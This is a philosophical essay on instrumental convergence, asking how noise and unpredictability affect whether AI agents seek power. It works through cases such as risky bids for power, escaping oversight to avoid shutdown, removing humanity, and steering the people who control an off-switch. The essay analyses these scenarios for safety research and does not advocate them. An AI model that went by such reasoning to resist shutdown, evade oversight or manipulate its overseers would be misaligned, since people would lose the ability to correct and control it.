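Permuted interiority, where A's region surrounds a relabelled copy of B's, is strictly convergent. A random agent is equally likely to prefer B or the copy. If it prefers the copy, it also prefers A, which offers everything in the copy and more. If it prefers B by a small enough margin, it may still choose A, because A improves a little on the copy in every direction. These cases make the agent more likely to choose A than B, but it can still choose B if it strongly prefers an outcome that B makes likely.

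### Noise that affects every option equally

Now suppose that, whatever the agent does, there is a probability *e* that chance replaces the result with a draw from a fixed lottery *Q*. A strategy that used to produce the lottery *L* now produces

(1 − *e*) × *L* + *e* × *Q*

In the triangle, every lottery moves the same fraction of the way towards *Q*. The agent's region keeps its shape but shrinks, and at *e* = 0.5 it is half as wide. If one region contained another before, it still does, and if it surrounded the other, it still does. For any *e* below 1, inclusion and interiority therefore survive. The advantage of position A over position B, measured in expected utility, becomes

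(1 − *e*) × (value of A − value of B)

This has the same sign as before, so no agent changes its choice. At *e* = 1, every option leads to *Q*, so the agent has no reason to prefer one over another.

Noise can make the relabelled definitions fail even when the preferences they are meant to capture stay the same. If *Q* makes some outcomes more likely than others, A's region and the relabelled copy of B's region may shrink towards different points, and one may no longer contain the other. Permuted interiority then no longer ranks the positions, although every agent makes the same choices as before. Irregular randomness can break the symmetry conditions of Turner and colleagues in the same way.

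Noise can change whether an agent seeks power if gaining power involves a loss that the noise doesn't reduce. Suppose power would raise an agent's expected utility by 0.3 without noise, and acquiring it lowers utility by 0.1 whatever happens later. If noise reduces the gain by a fraction *e*, the agent seeks power as long as (1 − *e*) × 0.3 is more than 0.1, so it stops when *e* passes two-thirds. With a loss of 0.01, it would stop only above about 97 percent. If noise reduced the loss by the same fraction as the gain, the agent would never stop.

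The same distinction matters for risky bids for power. Tarsney points out that if power is absolutely convergent, an agent will accept at least a small risk of a bad outcome to get it. Suppose an agent expects a utility of 0.6 if it leaves things alone, 0.9 if a bid for power succeeds and 0 if it fails. It will accept up to a one-in-three chance of failure. Now add noise with *e* = 0.5 and a *Q* worth 0.5 to the agent. If the noise also applies after a failed bid, the limit is still one in three. But if failure is permanent, say because people destroy the agent, failure is still worth 0. Success is then worth 0.7 and leaving things alone is worth 0.55, so the agent accepts only about a 21 percent chance of failure. Noise therefore deters the agent more when it affects the rewards of success but not the penalty for failure.

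An agent might also like or dislike seeking power for its own sake. Tarsney suggests that if we know nothing about an agent's preferences, it is no more likely to dislike seeking power than to like it, so agents might still be more likely than not to choose power. Noise would weaken this tendency. Suppose the value an agent places on seeking power for its own sake is equally likely to be anywhere from −0.1 to 0.1, and power has an advantage of 0.05. Without noise, 75 percent of such agents choose power. At *e* = 0.8, the advantage falls to 0.01 and only 55 percent do.

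### When gaining power exposes a plan to more noise

So far the noise has been the same for every option, but a plan to gain power first and use it later usually takes longer than acting at once. Suppose an agent that acts now reaches its goal with probability 0.4. If it gains power first, it will reach its goal with probability 0.9, but this takes five extra steps, each of which ruins the whole plan with probability *e*. Its chance of success is then

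0.9 × (1 − *e*)⁵

At *e* = 0.05 this is about 0.70, so gaining power first is better. At *e* = 0.2 it is about 0.29, so acting now is better. The break-even point is near *e* = 0.15. The longest detour worth taking is 80 steps at *e* = 0.01, 15 steps at *e* = 0.05 and 3 steps at *e* = 0.2.

This reversal is consistent with Tarsney's theorems. Suppose the agent can aim at any outcome and every failed plan leads to the same lottery. When *e* is below the break-even point, the set of lotteries the agent can reach by gaining power first contains the set it can reach by acting now. Above that point, the reverse is true. Acting now is then the more powerful option in Tarsney's sense, and every agent prefers it unless it is indifferent between success and failure. Agents still prefer the larger set, as the theorems imply, but acquiring money, computers or territory may no longer be the way to get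 it.

Unequal noise can also make acquiring resources more worthwhile. Suppose a task takes ten steps, and each step has a 0.1 probability of permanent failure. An agent that starts at once succeeds about 35 percent of the time. If it first spends three equally risky steps getting equipment that reduces the later failure rate to 0.02 per step, it succeeds about 60 percent of the time. Without noise, the agent would always succeed and have no use for the equipment. Whether noise makes a detour worthwhile therefore depends on how much risk the detour adds and how much it removes.

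These calculations assume that steps fail independently and that failures are final, but both assumptions are doubtful for current AI agents. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of language-model agents on long tasks, calls independent errors "a useful null model, not an empirically confirmed law" and finds that the evidence instead suggests that runs either go well or derail catastrophically. Clustered failures make long detours less risky than the formula implies. If one attempt in five is doomed and the rest meet no trouble, the five-step detour succeeds with probability 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, even though each step on its own still has a one-in-five chance of going wrong.

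Being able to repair mistakes also helps. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025), a study of how long language models can keep executing a task correctly, describes self-correction as promising where mistakes are easy to undo. If the agent in the five-step example could repeat a failed step, at *e* = 0.2 the detour would take 6.25 steps on average instead of five, and the noise would only delay the agent. But a takeover attempt would probably be much harder to repeat once people had noticed it.

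An agent may also be able to reduce *e*. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) breaks a task into the smallest possible parts so that a model makes fewer errors on each. Small gains in reliability per step can greatly increase the length of the tasks it can finish. But this reduces only the agent's own mistakes, not the risk that a storm cuts the power or an engineer finds the intruder, so progress on long tasks is only partial evidence of how well long plans would work in an unpredictable world.

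### Measuring control in bits

Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2005), in *Empowerment*, proposed a measure of control that takes noise into account without mentioning goals. They treat the world as a noisy telephone line from the agent's actions to what it later senses. Empowerment is the capacity of this line, the largest amount of information about its actions that the agent could make show up in its sensors. In symbols, it is the maximum, over all ways of choosing actions *A*, of

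H(*S*) − H(*S*, given *A*)

where *S* is what the agent senses and H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. In a world without noise, the second term is zero and empowerment is the logarithm, to base 2, of the number of distinguishable results the agent can bring about. With eight such results, it is 3 bits.

A switch with two positions shows the effect of noise. If the switch always works, it gives the agent 1 bit of control. If it does the opposite of what the agent wants with probability *e*, its capacity is

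1 + *e* log₂ *e* + (1 − *e*) log₂ (1 − *e*)

At an error rate of 11 percent, the switch gives the agent about 0.5 bits of control over the result. At 50 percent it gives none, because the result no longer depends on the agent's choice. At 100 percent it gives 1 bit, as it does with no errors, because a switch that is always wrong is as useful as one that is always right if the agent knows about the fault.

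As the error rate rises, empowerment falls faster than the switch's usefulness to an agent with a goal. At an error rate of 11 percent, the agent gets the result it wants 89 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for a coin toss. It keeps 78 percent of the advantage a perfect switch would give it, but only half the empowerment. At 40 percent, it keeps a fifth of the advantage but only about 3 percent of the empowerment. Expected utility depends on how far the agent can shift the probabilities, and a modest shift can be worth a lot if the stakes are high. Low empowerment is therefore weak evidence that an agent would not seek control.

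High empowerment isn't good evidence of usefulness either. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) compares empowerment with a measure based on a person's chances of reaching each of a range of possible goals. The paper describes interfaces that give a person unlimited influence over details irrelevant to every goal, and so score higher on empowerment than an interface that would let the person achieve any of the goals. In simulations of random one-step environments, where this problem could not arise, the measures were correlated but agreed on the best state only about half the time.

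Their goal-based measure also favors reliability, because it raises each chance of success to a power greater than 1 before adding them up. With an exponent of 2, certainty of achieving one goal counts as 1, while a 50% chance of achieving each of two goals counts as 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5. If noise multiplies all the chances by 1 − *e*, every state's total shrinks in the same proportion and the ranking stays the same, as it did for Tarsney's regions.

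Researchers have also built agents that try to increase their own empowerment. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in an introduction also titled *Empowerment*, note that an agent with no empowerment is, by this measure, equivalent to a dead one, so an agent that maximises empowerment will avoid death without being told to. It will also avoid noise. Klyubin and colleagues point out that an agent can increase its empowerment by moving to parts of the world where its actions have less noisy effects.

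*Empowerment and State-dependent Noise* (Salge, Glackin and Polani, also 2013) tested how this affects an agent's behaviour around others. It simulated two agents on a flat surface. The first steered towards whichever position would give it the most empowerment over the next four steps. Most of its paths led to a collision when the other agent moved predictably in a straight line, but only three did when the other agent turned at random. Collisions themselves did little harm to the first agent's empowerment, but it lost control when it could not predict where a collision would send it.

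This suggests that an agent seeking control might keep away from unpredictable people. But the simulated agent could only steer and had no way to disable the other agent, so the experiment doesn't show whether it would have preferred disabling the other agent to avoiding it. Salge and colleagues also distinguish truly random behaviour from behaviour that an agent hasn't yet learnt to predict. They speculate that an agent with a longer horizon might gain by interacting with an unpredictable neighbour, because it would learn the neighbour's habits and have more control later. People's behaviour can also be partly learnt, so it might seem random to a capable learner only at first.

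Empowerment is attractive because, unlike inclusion and interiority, it gives every position a number and so can rank any two positions. *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (2025) uses it as a proxy for how capable such agents are. But Tarsney proves that no complete ranking can do what the instrumental convergence thesis requires.

### Why no measure of power can rank every position

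The proof uses a choice between two kinds of influence. With ten outcomes, Position A lets the agent rule out one, leaving the other nine equally likely. Position B lets the agent favour one, giving that outcome a probability of 3/12 and each of the others 1/12.

An agent that is easy to please values nine outcomes at 1 and the remaining one at 0. At A it can rule out the bad outcome and get an expected utility of 1, while at B it can get at most 11/12, so it prefers A. An agent that is hard to please values one outcome at 1 and the rest at 0. It gets 1/9 at A and 3/12 at B, so it prefers B. Nearly all randomly generated agents will therefore choose A if nearly all are easy to please, and B if nearly all are hard to please. Both distributions of goals treat the outcomes alike and can satisfy Tarsney's other conditions, so any ranking of A and B, even a tie, is wrong for some permitted distribution.

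The numbers depend on how many outcomes there are, but the argument works for three or more. It applies to empowerment and to any other measure that assigns each position a number. Noise that affects all options equally doesn't help, because it leaves every agent's preference unchanged.

The first agent would use power to guard against rare disasters, and the second would use it to make a rare success more likely. Knowing that an AI system seeks power would not tell us which of these purposes it has, and the two might lead to very different behaviour. A system protecting a good situation might stockpile spare parts, while one that needs an unlikely success might risk everything on a single attempt.

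### When near-absolute power is within reach

Tarsney argues that this problem matters less for agents that could gain absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. Absolute power makes every lottery in the triangle available, so no agent can rank another position above it. Nearly absolute power is almost as attractive, because small changes in the available lotteries change expected utility only slightly. An agent might therefore make large sacrifices or take large risks to get it, unless its prospects are already very good.

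He contrasts this with a world of many powerful agents, like the human world today, where nobody can hope for anything close to absolute power. There, seeking power usually brings great risks and rules out some attractive options, such as a quiet private life, so convergence may be of little use for predicting what agents will do.

Tarsney leaves open how likely random agents are to seek power when their chance of success is limited, but a simple case has an exact answer. Suppose that a bid for absolute power succeeds with probability *p* and otherwise leads to failure, the worst outcome for every agent. There are *n* other outcomes, one of which the agent gets if it does nothing, and all utilities are independent and uniform. One agent in *n* already has its favourite outcome and never makes a bid. For the rest, what they already have is equally likely to lie anywhere between the worst outcome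 and the best, so a fraction *p* of them make the bid. The overall share is

*p* × (1 − 1/*n*)

With 100 possible outcomes, about 89 percent of agents would make a bid for power that has a 90 percent chance of success, but only about 10 percent would make one that has a 10 percent chance. If the only obstacles were ten rivals, each with an independent 10 percent chance of stopping the bid, about 35 percent of agents would try. With twenty such rivals, about 12 percent would. These results fit Tarsney's view.

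The gradual decline depends on what happens if the agent does nothing. If doing nothing instead gives an equal chance of each of a very large number of outcomes, nearly every agent expects about 0.5 from it. Nearly all agents then make the bid when *p* is clearly above one-half, and almost none do when it is clearly below. A little extra noise could therefore change almost every agent's choice or almost none, depending on whether it moves *p* across one-half.

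Even a low share may be worrying. Tarsney says a 50/50 chance of power-seeking in the first superintelligent agent would be more than enough to worry about. But these shares describe random goals, and Thorstad would object that actual AI systems won't have those. Considering absolute power does help answer another of Thorstad's objections, that showing power is useful doesn't show how much of it agents would seek. If agents could gain absolute power with little sacrifice or risk, few would have a reason to stop short, apart from scruples or a dislike of power itself.

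An agent can have absolute power without taking it from anyone else. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza who all want the same toppings but would accept whatever any one of them suggested. Each has absolute power over the pizza. Conflict arises when agents want different things and won't give way, because then an agent can be sure of getting what it wants only if the others can't prevent it.

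Strictly speaking, an unpredictable world puts absolute power, the ability to guarantee any chosen outcome, out of reach. If, with probability *e*, chance replaces the result with a draw from *Q*, the agent can give its chosen outcome a probability of 1 − *e* plus whatever *Q* contributes. This total is less than 1 unless *Q* always produces that outcome. But at *e* = 0.01, the agent still keeps 99 percent of the advantage that absolute power would have given it over leaving everything to *Q*.

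How close an agent can get to absolute power depends on how many details its goal requires it to get right. An agent that can settle each of 100 independent details with 99 percent reliability will get all of them right only about 37 percent of the time, so near-absolute power would be very hard to achieve if its goal required every detail to be right. A goal such as making many machine parts doesn't require this, because a few failures hardly affect the total.

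Information theory sets a more general limit. *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control* (Touchette and Lloyd, 2000) measures control by how much uncertainty an agent removes, and shows that observing a system can improve control by at most the information the observation provides. Suppose a machine is equally likely to be in any of eight states, which is 3 bits of uncertainty, and the agent can only shift it from one state to another. Without observing the machine, the agent can't reduce the uncertainty about its final state. To force the machine into one chosen state, the agent needs 3 bits of information about the machine's current state. If it gets only 2, at least 1 bit of uncertainty remains, as much as in a coin toss.

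A controller must keep observing a system as long as disturbances continue. *Passive Entropy Rate Bounds the Information Required for Feedback Control* (2026) relates the information a controller needs to the rate at which the system would generate entropy if left alone. Controlling a noisier world therefore requires more information, and an agent may have to acquire sensors and computers just to keep the control it already has.

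Neither limit shows that near-absolute power is impossible. A thermostat keeps a room within a degree of its target through weather it can't forecast, because it measures the temperature and corrects the error before it grows. An agent could control much of an unpredictable world in the same way if it could observe disturbances and respond in time. A first bid for power over people is harder to control this way because, if failure is permanent, the agent may not learn that its plan has gone wrong until it is too late to respond.

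## Whether agents prefer to leave less to chance

Tarsney's theorems rank positions by what an agent could bring about from them. Gallow asks which acts an agent would choose if we knew nothing about its final goal. Unpredictability directly affects the answer, because agents with random goals favour acts whose results are easier to foresee. This preference can count against some of the instrumental goals on Bostrom's list.

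### Goals drawn at random

Gallow starts from the orthogonality thesis, which holds that intelligence puts no limit on what an agent wants. If that is true, building a superintelligence without designing its goals is like drawing those goals at random. Gallow represents goals as a function that gives each "world" (a way everything could turn out) a number for how well it satisfies the agent. In the random draw, each world's value has the same average, is as likely to be above that average as equally far below it, and is independent of the other worlds' values. In a decision among *n* acts, an act counts as convergent if it has the highest expected utility in more than 1/*n* of the draws.

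The results depend on how much a world includes. Two different acts can lead to the same world in a small-world decision, but not in a grand-world decision, where each world includes at least the agent's choice. In a grand-world decision, the agent may therefore care how it reached a result as well as what the result was. Suppose that for every world there is an act certain to bring it about, and that there is one further act whose result the agent can't foresee. In the small-world version, no goal makes the uncertain act better than all the others, because an agent with a favourite world can choose the act that guarantees it. In the grand-world version, some agents prefer the uncertain act because they would rather not know what is coming.

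Gallow thinks the argument for catastrophe concerns grand-world decisions. An agent that wants digits of pi might prefer to spend its time calculating rather than attacking humanity, and a model shouldn't rule that preference out in advance.

The first important result, Proposition 3, is that for any two acts in a one-off decision, a random agent is as likely to prefer the first as the second. The difference between the acts' expected utilities is a weighted sum of independent values, each symmetric about the same average, so it is as likely to be positive as negative. The result also holds in small worlds.

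It follows that in a one-off choice, an agent with randomly sampled desires is as likely to prefer attempting a takeover as not attempting one, however risky the attempt. The factory system, by contrast, gave up its takeover plan when the chance of success fell below one in three, because failure was worthless for its goal. Under random sampling, a failed takeover is as likely to please the agent as a successful one. The sampling therefore accounts for how widely an act spreads its results, but not for the ordinary reason to avoid risks, which is that some results are bad.

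### Why the uncertain act is seldom the best

Spread starts to matter when there are three or more acts. Gallow measures how little an act leaves to chance by what the paper calls its magnitude:

magnitude(*A*) = √(Σ P(world, given *A*)²)

An act with one certain outcome has magnitude 1. An act that spreads its probability evenly over four worlds has magnitude √(4 × 1/16) = 0.5. By Proposition 4, the higher an act's magnitude in a grand-world decision, the more likely it is to be the best, if the other acts stay the same. This assumes that the value of each world follows the same normal distribution (the bell curve).

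Suppose an agent has three acts, two with certain outcomes and one with four equally likely outcomes. The uncertain act is best about 28 percent of the time, and each certain act about 36 percent. The uncertain act's expected utility is an average of four independent values. High values tend to offset low ones, so the average is usually near the middle of the range. The uncertain act is also worst about 28 percent of the time, and it ranks second about 44 percent of the time.

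Spreading the third act over more outcomes lowers the probability that a random agent chooses it, but never below 25 percent. In the limit, the act is worth exactly the average, so it is best whenever both certain acts are worth less than the average, which happens 25 percent of the time. Proposition 5 generalises this minimum to grand-world decisions with *n* acts, where a random agent chooses any given act with probability at least 1/2ⁿ⁻¹.

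With three acts the bias is slight, but it grows with the number of alternatives. If nine acts have certain outcomes and a tenth has four possible outcomes, the tenth is best only about 2.3 percent of the time, compared with 10.9 percent for each of the others. If one act has a certain outcome and nine each have four possible outcomes, the certain act is best about 24 percent of the time. Proposition 3 also implies that no act can be best more than half the time, because the best act must be better than every alternative, and an act is better than any single alternative only half the time. Gallow makes the related point that a bias towards an act doesn't make the act likely. People asked for a number between one and a billion are more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but they are very unlikely to say either.

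Noise that affects every act equally leaves these shares unchanged, because they depend only on the ratios between magnitudes. Suppose half the time an accident sends the agent to one of a vast number of unrelated worlds. All three magnitudes in the first example fall by half, but the uncertain act is still best about 28 percent of the time.

### Keeping choices open is different from staying alive

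Decisions about gaining power usually have several stages, and philosophers disagree about how a rational agent should handle them. A resolute agent picks the best complete plan at the start and sticks to it. A sophisticated agent predicts what it will want to do at each later stage and takes the best first step given those predictions. Gallow finds that both kinds of agent tend to pick options that leave them more choices later if their goals are random.

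In the paper's example, Take or Wait, the agent sees a different prize each day and can either take it, which ends the game, or wait. Suppose there are five prizes and the agent must take the last one if it gets that far. The agent stops on the first day only if the first prize is better than all four others, so four agents in five wait.

This bias persists even when the environment is quite noisy. If waiting carries a 50 percent risk of an accident that ends the game with a separate outcome, about 67 percent of agents still wait when values are normally distributed. At a 90 percent risk, about 53 percent do. The share never falls below half, but only because agents are as likely to favor the accident's outcome as any other. If every agent considered the accident a disaster, a high enough risk would lead most of them to take the first prize instead of waiting.

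Gallow uses Russian roulette to show that an agent that likes having choices might not protect its life. At each stage the agent can take a safe option, which keeps it alive and ends the game, or pull the trigger, which kills it with probability one in six. If it survives, it gets the same choice again. More plans begin with pulling the trigger than with taking the safe option, so a resolute agent with random goals is much more likely to pull it. If the game allows only one pull, the two choices are equally likely by Proposition 3. If it allows two, about 64 percent of agents pull the trigger at least once.

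This result is valid for random goals, but it is an odd basis for predicting how any agent we might build would behave. It assumes that the value an agent places on being alive after one pull is independent of the value it places on being alive after none, and that the agent is as likely to welcome death as to regret it. A system that makes machine parts would value being alive equally in both cases, and it would make no parts if it were dead. In Tarsney's model, where outcomes need not include how the agent reached them, survival is convergent.

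Gallow finds a bias towards one item on Bostrom's list, keeping one's present goals. Suppose an agent can either keep its desires and then choose between *a* and *b*, or adopt new desires that will make it choose *a*. Keeping its desires gives it the better of two worlds, while changing them gives it a third. If the three worlds' values are identically distributed, the third is best only one time in three, so two agents in three keep their desires. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (Southan, Ward and Semler, 2025) argues, however, that instrumental rationality does not require an agent to preserve its goals.

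### Technology, learning and similar outcomes

Gallow sees no reason to think that the other items on Bostrom's list, acquiring resources, better technology or better cognition, generally leave less to chance. An agent that improves its own mind may even leave more to chance, because it can't foresee which choices it will make afterwards. Keeping a new and disruptive agent alive may also leave more to chance than ending its life. If so, unpredictability counts against parts of the list. Gallow concludes that the instrumental convergence thesis contains "some grains of truth" but is mostly false, and that the biases do not on their own make catastrophe the default outcome.

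Critics of a draft objected that none of its models includes an act, such as improving one's technology, that helps an agent pursue its goals later. They added that Proposition 3 compares complete plans. Any two complete plans could be equally likely to win a head-to-head comparison even if nearly all the best plans began with the same step. Take or Wait has this structure because most of its plans begin with the favoured step.

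The dispute depends on what agents are assumed to want, as a small example shows. An agent on a straight road has ten moves, each of one metre to the left or right. It can use its first move to get an engine, after which each of the other nine moves takes it ten metres. Without the engine it can finish in any of 11 places, and with it in any of 10. If it values all 21 results independently, it chooses the engine 48 percent of the time. An agent that wants to get as far as possible in one direction always chooses the engine, which takes it 90 metres instead of 10, but one that wants to stop exactly four metres to the right never does.

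So the engine is convergent only if nearby places have similar values, and independence rules that out. The critics proposed smoother random goals, in which similar worlds satisfy an agent to a similar degree. Such goals seem closer to any that people would give a machine or that training would produce. Tarsney doesn't assume independence either.

Smoothness also weakens the bias against uncertainty. In the earlier three-act example, suppose the values of the four worlds that could follow the uncertain act have a correlation of 0.5, while worlds that follow different acts remain uncorrelated. The uncertain act's share then rises from 28 to 31 percent. An unreliable engine may still be well worth having. If each ten-metre move went the wrong way with probability *q*, the agent that wants distance would expect to travel 90 × (1 − 2*q*) metres, so it would buy the engine as long as *q* was below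 44 percent.

Learning is a harder case for Gallow's measure. Suppose a prize is equally likely to be behind either of two doors. An agent wins half the time if it guesses, and can always win if it looks first. If worlds are distinguished by which door the agent opened as well as whether it won, both plans lead to two equally likely worlds and have the same magnitude, 0.71, so by this measure looking first leaves as much to chance as guessing. If worlds are distinguished only by whether the agent won, looking first has magnitude 1.

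Even under Gallow's own sampling, about 58 percent of random agents with normally distributed values prefer to look before choosing a door, because they can then base the choice on what they see. Here the bias towards more choices makes agents more likely to prefer learning, and the bias against chance does not make them less likely to.

Tarsney argues more generally that an agent can always ignore free information, whether it comes from gathering evidence or from getting better at interpreting it, and act as it would have anyway. The information therefore never removes anything from the set of lotteries the agent can choose from, and may add to it.

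A puzzle in Gallow's paper shows a limit of this argument. A predictor who is never wrong has already given an agent 100 paperclips if it foresaw that the agent would later hand one back. Before choosing whether to do so, the agent can either learn the prediction or give up 90 paperclips to avoid learning it. Once the agent knows the prediction, it has no reason to hand anything back. A sophisticated agent that judges acts by how welcome the news of them would be foresees this, gives up the 90 to stay ignorant and ends up with nine paperclips. A resolute one learns the prediction, hands back the single paperclip anyway and ends up with 99. Knowledge can therefore leave an agent worse off when somebody has predicted how it would react to that knowledge. This could sometimes happen when an agent deals with other agents, but not when it deals only with nature.

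### An incentive that doesn't depend on random goals

Clark (2026), in *The Veto Variable*, replies to Gallow without sampling any goals. Many goals take time, and during that time the agent has to keep running and keep the same goal. People who can switch it off or redirect it may do so for reasons it can't fully predict, such as caution, mercy, boredom or fear. If *X* is how much the agent would expect to achieve if nobody ever intervened, *v* is the probability of intervention and *L* is the average loss from it, the agent can expect to achieve

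*X* − *v* × *L*

All else equal, a lower *v* is therefore better for any goal of this kind. This argument doesn't depend on how common such goals are among all possible goals. Clark accepts that Gallow's analysis finds no bias towards survival, but derives the value of survival from the goal itself, since an agent that people shut down early achieves less.

The derivation assumes that the agent sees no benefit in people correcting its goal or its mistakes. An agent that expected its overseers to catch enough errors would be better off with oversight. Clark also concedes that we can't make a prediction from the direction of an incentive without knowing its size. Suppose *X* is 100, the chance of intervention is 10 percent and an intervention loses the agent 60 on average. Oversight then lowers the agent's expected value by 6. An attempt to escape oversight that works half the time recovers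 at most 3 on average, so if the attempt uses up 4, the agent won't try it. The less often people intervene, the less the agent could gain by stopping them.

This reply shows that an argument for why agents would avoid shutdown doesn't need to assume random goals. But it does assume that the agent's goal takes time and that the agent sees no value in correction. Thorstad, in a section headed "Nothing from nothing", takes Gallow's lesson to be that arguments about power-seeking need substantive assumptions about agents' motivations. He adds that they may also need assumptions about how a system is built, how well it can learn values and how people train it. Clark's argument does rely on substantive assumptions about motivation. It is easy to accept that a goal takes time if the agent has a long project, but much more doubtful that the agent sees no value in correction, and Clark says it is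 contested how often this is true in practice.

### Making the world easier to predict

If agents do better when they can foresee results, they may have a reason to make the world more predictable. Jeffrey Heninger and Aysja Johnson, writing for AI Impacts, suggest that this is itself an example of instrumental convergence. Designed objects tend not to be chaotic, because things are easier to design when the designer knows how their parts will behave. Engineers run solid objects on tracks and try to keep fluids flowing smoothly, and city planners try to do the same for traffic. Heninger and Johnson relate this to James C. Scott's observation that planned forests, farms, cities and societies tend to be less complex than unplanned ones.

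A simple case supports the idea. Suppose a task takes five uninterrupted days and people switch the machine off one day in seven. If that day is always Sunday, the agent can start on Monday and always finish. If each day carries an independent one-in-seven chance of interruption, an attempt succeeds only about 46 percent of the time. People interrupt the machine equally often on average in both cases, but the agent can schedule the task around predictable interruptions. This benefit doesn't depend on what the task is for, so predictability is plausibly useful for a wide range of goals.

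Still, predictability is only sometimes useful. The factory system, for which every part counted equally, lost nothing when a coin toss decided whether it made 50 parts or 150. Heninger and Johnson also list cases in which people want chaos. Dice depend on it, turbulence mixes liquids and helps sediment settle during water purification, and some lasers use chaotic reflections to spread energy evenly. An agent with rivals may want to be unpredictable itself, like a person playing rock-paper-scissors against a good opponent. Heninger and Johnson say it is unclear what their suggestion implies for any practical decision.

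Scott's examples are also awkward evidence for a convergent goal. Heninger and Johnson cite his book, which is subtitled *How Certain Schemes to Improve the Human Condition Have Failed*. A planner can make a system easier to predict by removing what made it work. Human planners also simplify partly because they can't keep track of a complicated system. A more capable agent could track more detail and would have less need to simplify, except where chaos prevents prediction however capable the agent is.

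Even where predictability is valuable, changing the world is only one way to get its benefits. The agent with the five-day task could ask people for a schedule, split the task into shorter ones, or save its work each night so that an interruption would make it lose at most a day's work. Any of these would probably be easier and safer than preventing people from touching the switch. The value claim therefore looks fairly strong for predictability, but the pursuit claim holds only in the weak sense that agents will often do something about surprises that would set them back.

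### Whether removing people would leave less to chance

An AI that prefers to leave less to chance might remove people because they are hard to predict. Gallow objects that human resistance could make the attempt itself a gamble. This objection depends on comparing whole plans, and not just the worlds they lead to. Gallow also doubts that a world without people would be more predictable, and suggests that the bias towards more choices might count against removing them, because other agents tend to force more decisions on us.

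The point about human resistance is strong for an agent with a short project but weaker over a long period, because resistance adds uncertainty once, while living with people keeps adding it. Suppose an attempt to remove people could go in 100 equally likely ways, and that the number of equally likely histories grows tenfold each year with people and ninefold each year without them. After *T* years there are 10ᵀ possible histories if the agent leaves people alone and 100 × 9ᵀ if it removes them. Leaving people alone therefore leaves less to chance for the first 43 years, and removing them does from the 44th year on. If the number of histories grew as fast without people as with them, which might happen if weather and other chaotic processes caused most of the growth, removing people would always leave more to chance.

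The number of possible histories matters only to an agent that cares about their details. Most goals would depend more on whether something ruins the agent's project. Suppose that each year people have a 0.8 percent chance of ruining it and other accidents have a 0.2 percent chance, for a total of about 1 percent. If an attempt to remove people has a 50 percent chance of failing and ending the project, it improves the project's chances only if the project must last more than about 86 years. That threshold is about 13 years if the chance of failure is 10 percent, and 286 years if it is 90 percent. Yudkowsky and Soares expect a superintelligence to choose fast plans that leave people few decisions, which would lower both the chance of failure and the threshold.

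This calculation leaves out the work people do for the agent, such as running power stations, making chips and repairing machines. Clark counts the loss of this support as a disadvantage of removing them. If the agent's equipment failed more often without people than with them, removing them would make the project less safe, however long it lasted. So an agent would have this kind of reason to remove people only if its project was long, its attempt was likely to succeed and it could already maintain itself.

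An AI system would also have to find removing humanity better than the many alternatives. Scott's planners arranged their cities to be easier to oversee rather than getting rid of the people in them. An AI system could make people more predictable by controlling what they know, which choices they face or who supervises it. Clark thinks even a system whose goal required human beings to exist and flourish would have an incentive to use such methods. That goal would rule out removing humanity, but unless it also included people's informed control over the system, it would not rule out steering the few people who can switch it off.

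## When uncertainty makes flexible resources more or less valuable

An agent that can't make its world more predictable can still prepare for surprises. If the factory system knew that a particular bearing would fail on the fortieth day, it could order only that bearing. If it doesn't know what will fail, it has a reason to keep money, spare power or a workshop that can make many kinds of parts. Unpredictability therefore seems to strengthen the case for instrumental convergence. Even an agent with one specific goal may need general-purpose means, because it could end up in many different circumstances. Unlike Gallow's bias towards more choices, this reason does not depend on drawing goals at random.

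Economists and control engineers have worked out when uncertainty makes flexible resources more valuable, and some of their results show that it can make them less valuable. Tarsney applies one of these results, on free information, to AI agents. Applying the others to AI is an inference not found in the original work.

### Whether the agent finds out in time

Suppose an agent will soon need either a pump or a generator, but doesn't know which. It can guess and build one now, which is worth 1 if the guess is right and 0 if it is wrong. Or it can keep its money and buy one later, after a signal about which it needs. Buying later is less efficient, so it is worth 0.8 if the signal is right and 0 if it is wrong. If the guess is right with probability *p* and the signal with probability *a*, building now has an expected value of *p* and keeping the money has an expected value of 0.8 × *a*.

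At *p* = 0.5, flexibility yields 0.8 with a perfect signal and 0.4 with a useless one, while committing yields 0.5 in either case. The two options are equal when the signal is right 62.5 percent of the time. With ten equally likely needs instead of two, committing yields 0.1, while flexibility yields 0.8 with a perfect signal and 0.08 with a useless one. A wider range of possible needs therefore makes flexible resources far more attractive, but only to an agent that will find out what it needs while it can still act.

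An environment can be called unpredictable whether the uncertainty resolves in time to act or may never resolve. A farmer can't forecast a drought months ahead but can see one when it comes, so a full water tank is useful. Someone choosing between two untested medicines may never learn which would have worked better, so being able to afford both helps little.

The signal is also useless without the flexibility. An agent that has already built the pump gains nothing by learning that it needed a generator. The agent gets at most 0.5 with only the money or only the signal, but 0.8 with both. So an agent in an unpredictable world has a reason to gather both resources and information.

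### Good's theorem

The statistician I. J. Good proved a general result about information in a paper published in 1967. Frank Ramsey had already reached it in an unpublished note, and Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, finds another forerunner in a paper that Hosiasson published in 1931. Suppose an agent can either choose an act now or first make a free observation and then choose. Good's theorem is that it never expects to do worse by observing first:

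Σ P(*e*) × max EU(*A*, given *e*) ≥ max Σ P(*e*) × EU(*A*, given *e*)

On the left, the agent picks the best act *A* for each possible observation *e*. On the right, it picks one act for all of them, which is the same as choosing now. The left side can't be lower, since the agent can always ignore free information, and it is higher if the observation might lead the agent to a better act.

The proof does not depend on what the agent wants, so the theorem also applies to agents with unknown goals, which is how Tarsney uses it. Tarsney admits that information is almost never free but thinks the theorem is still a useful idealisation.

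The proof also requires that the agent maximise expected utility, that it update its beliefs in the standard Bayesian way, and that making the observation not affect the events on which its acts depend. Schwarz calls the unqualified conclusion "clearly false" in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*. The usual reply, which the philosopher Wheeler describes as part of Bayesian lore, is that the supposed exceptions involve a hidden cost of learning.

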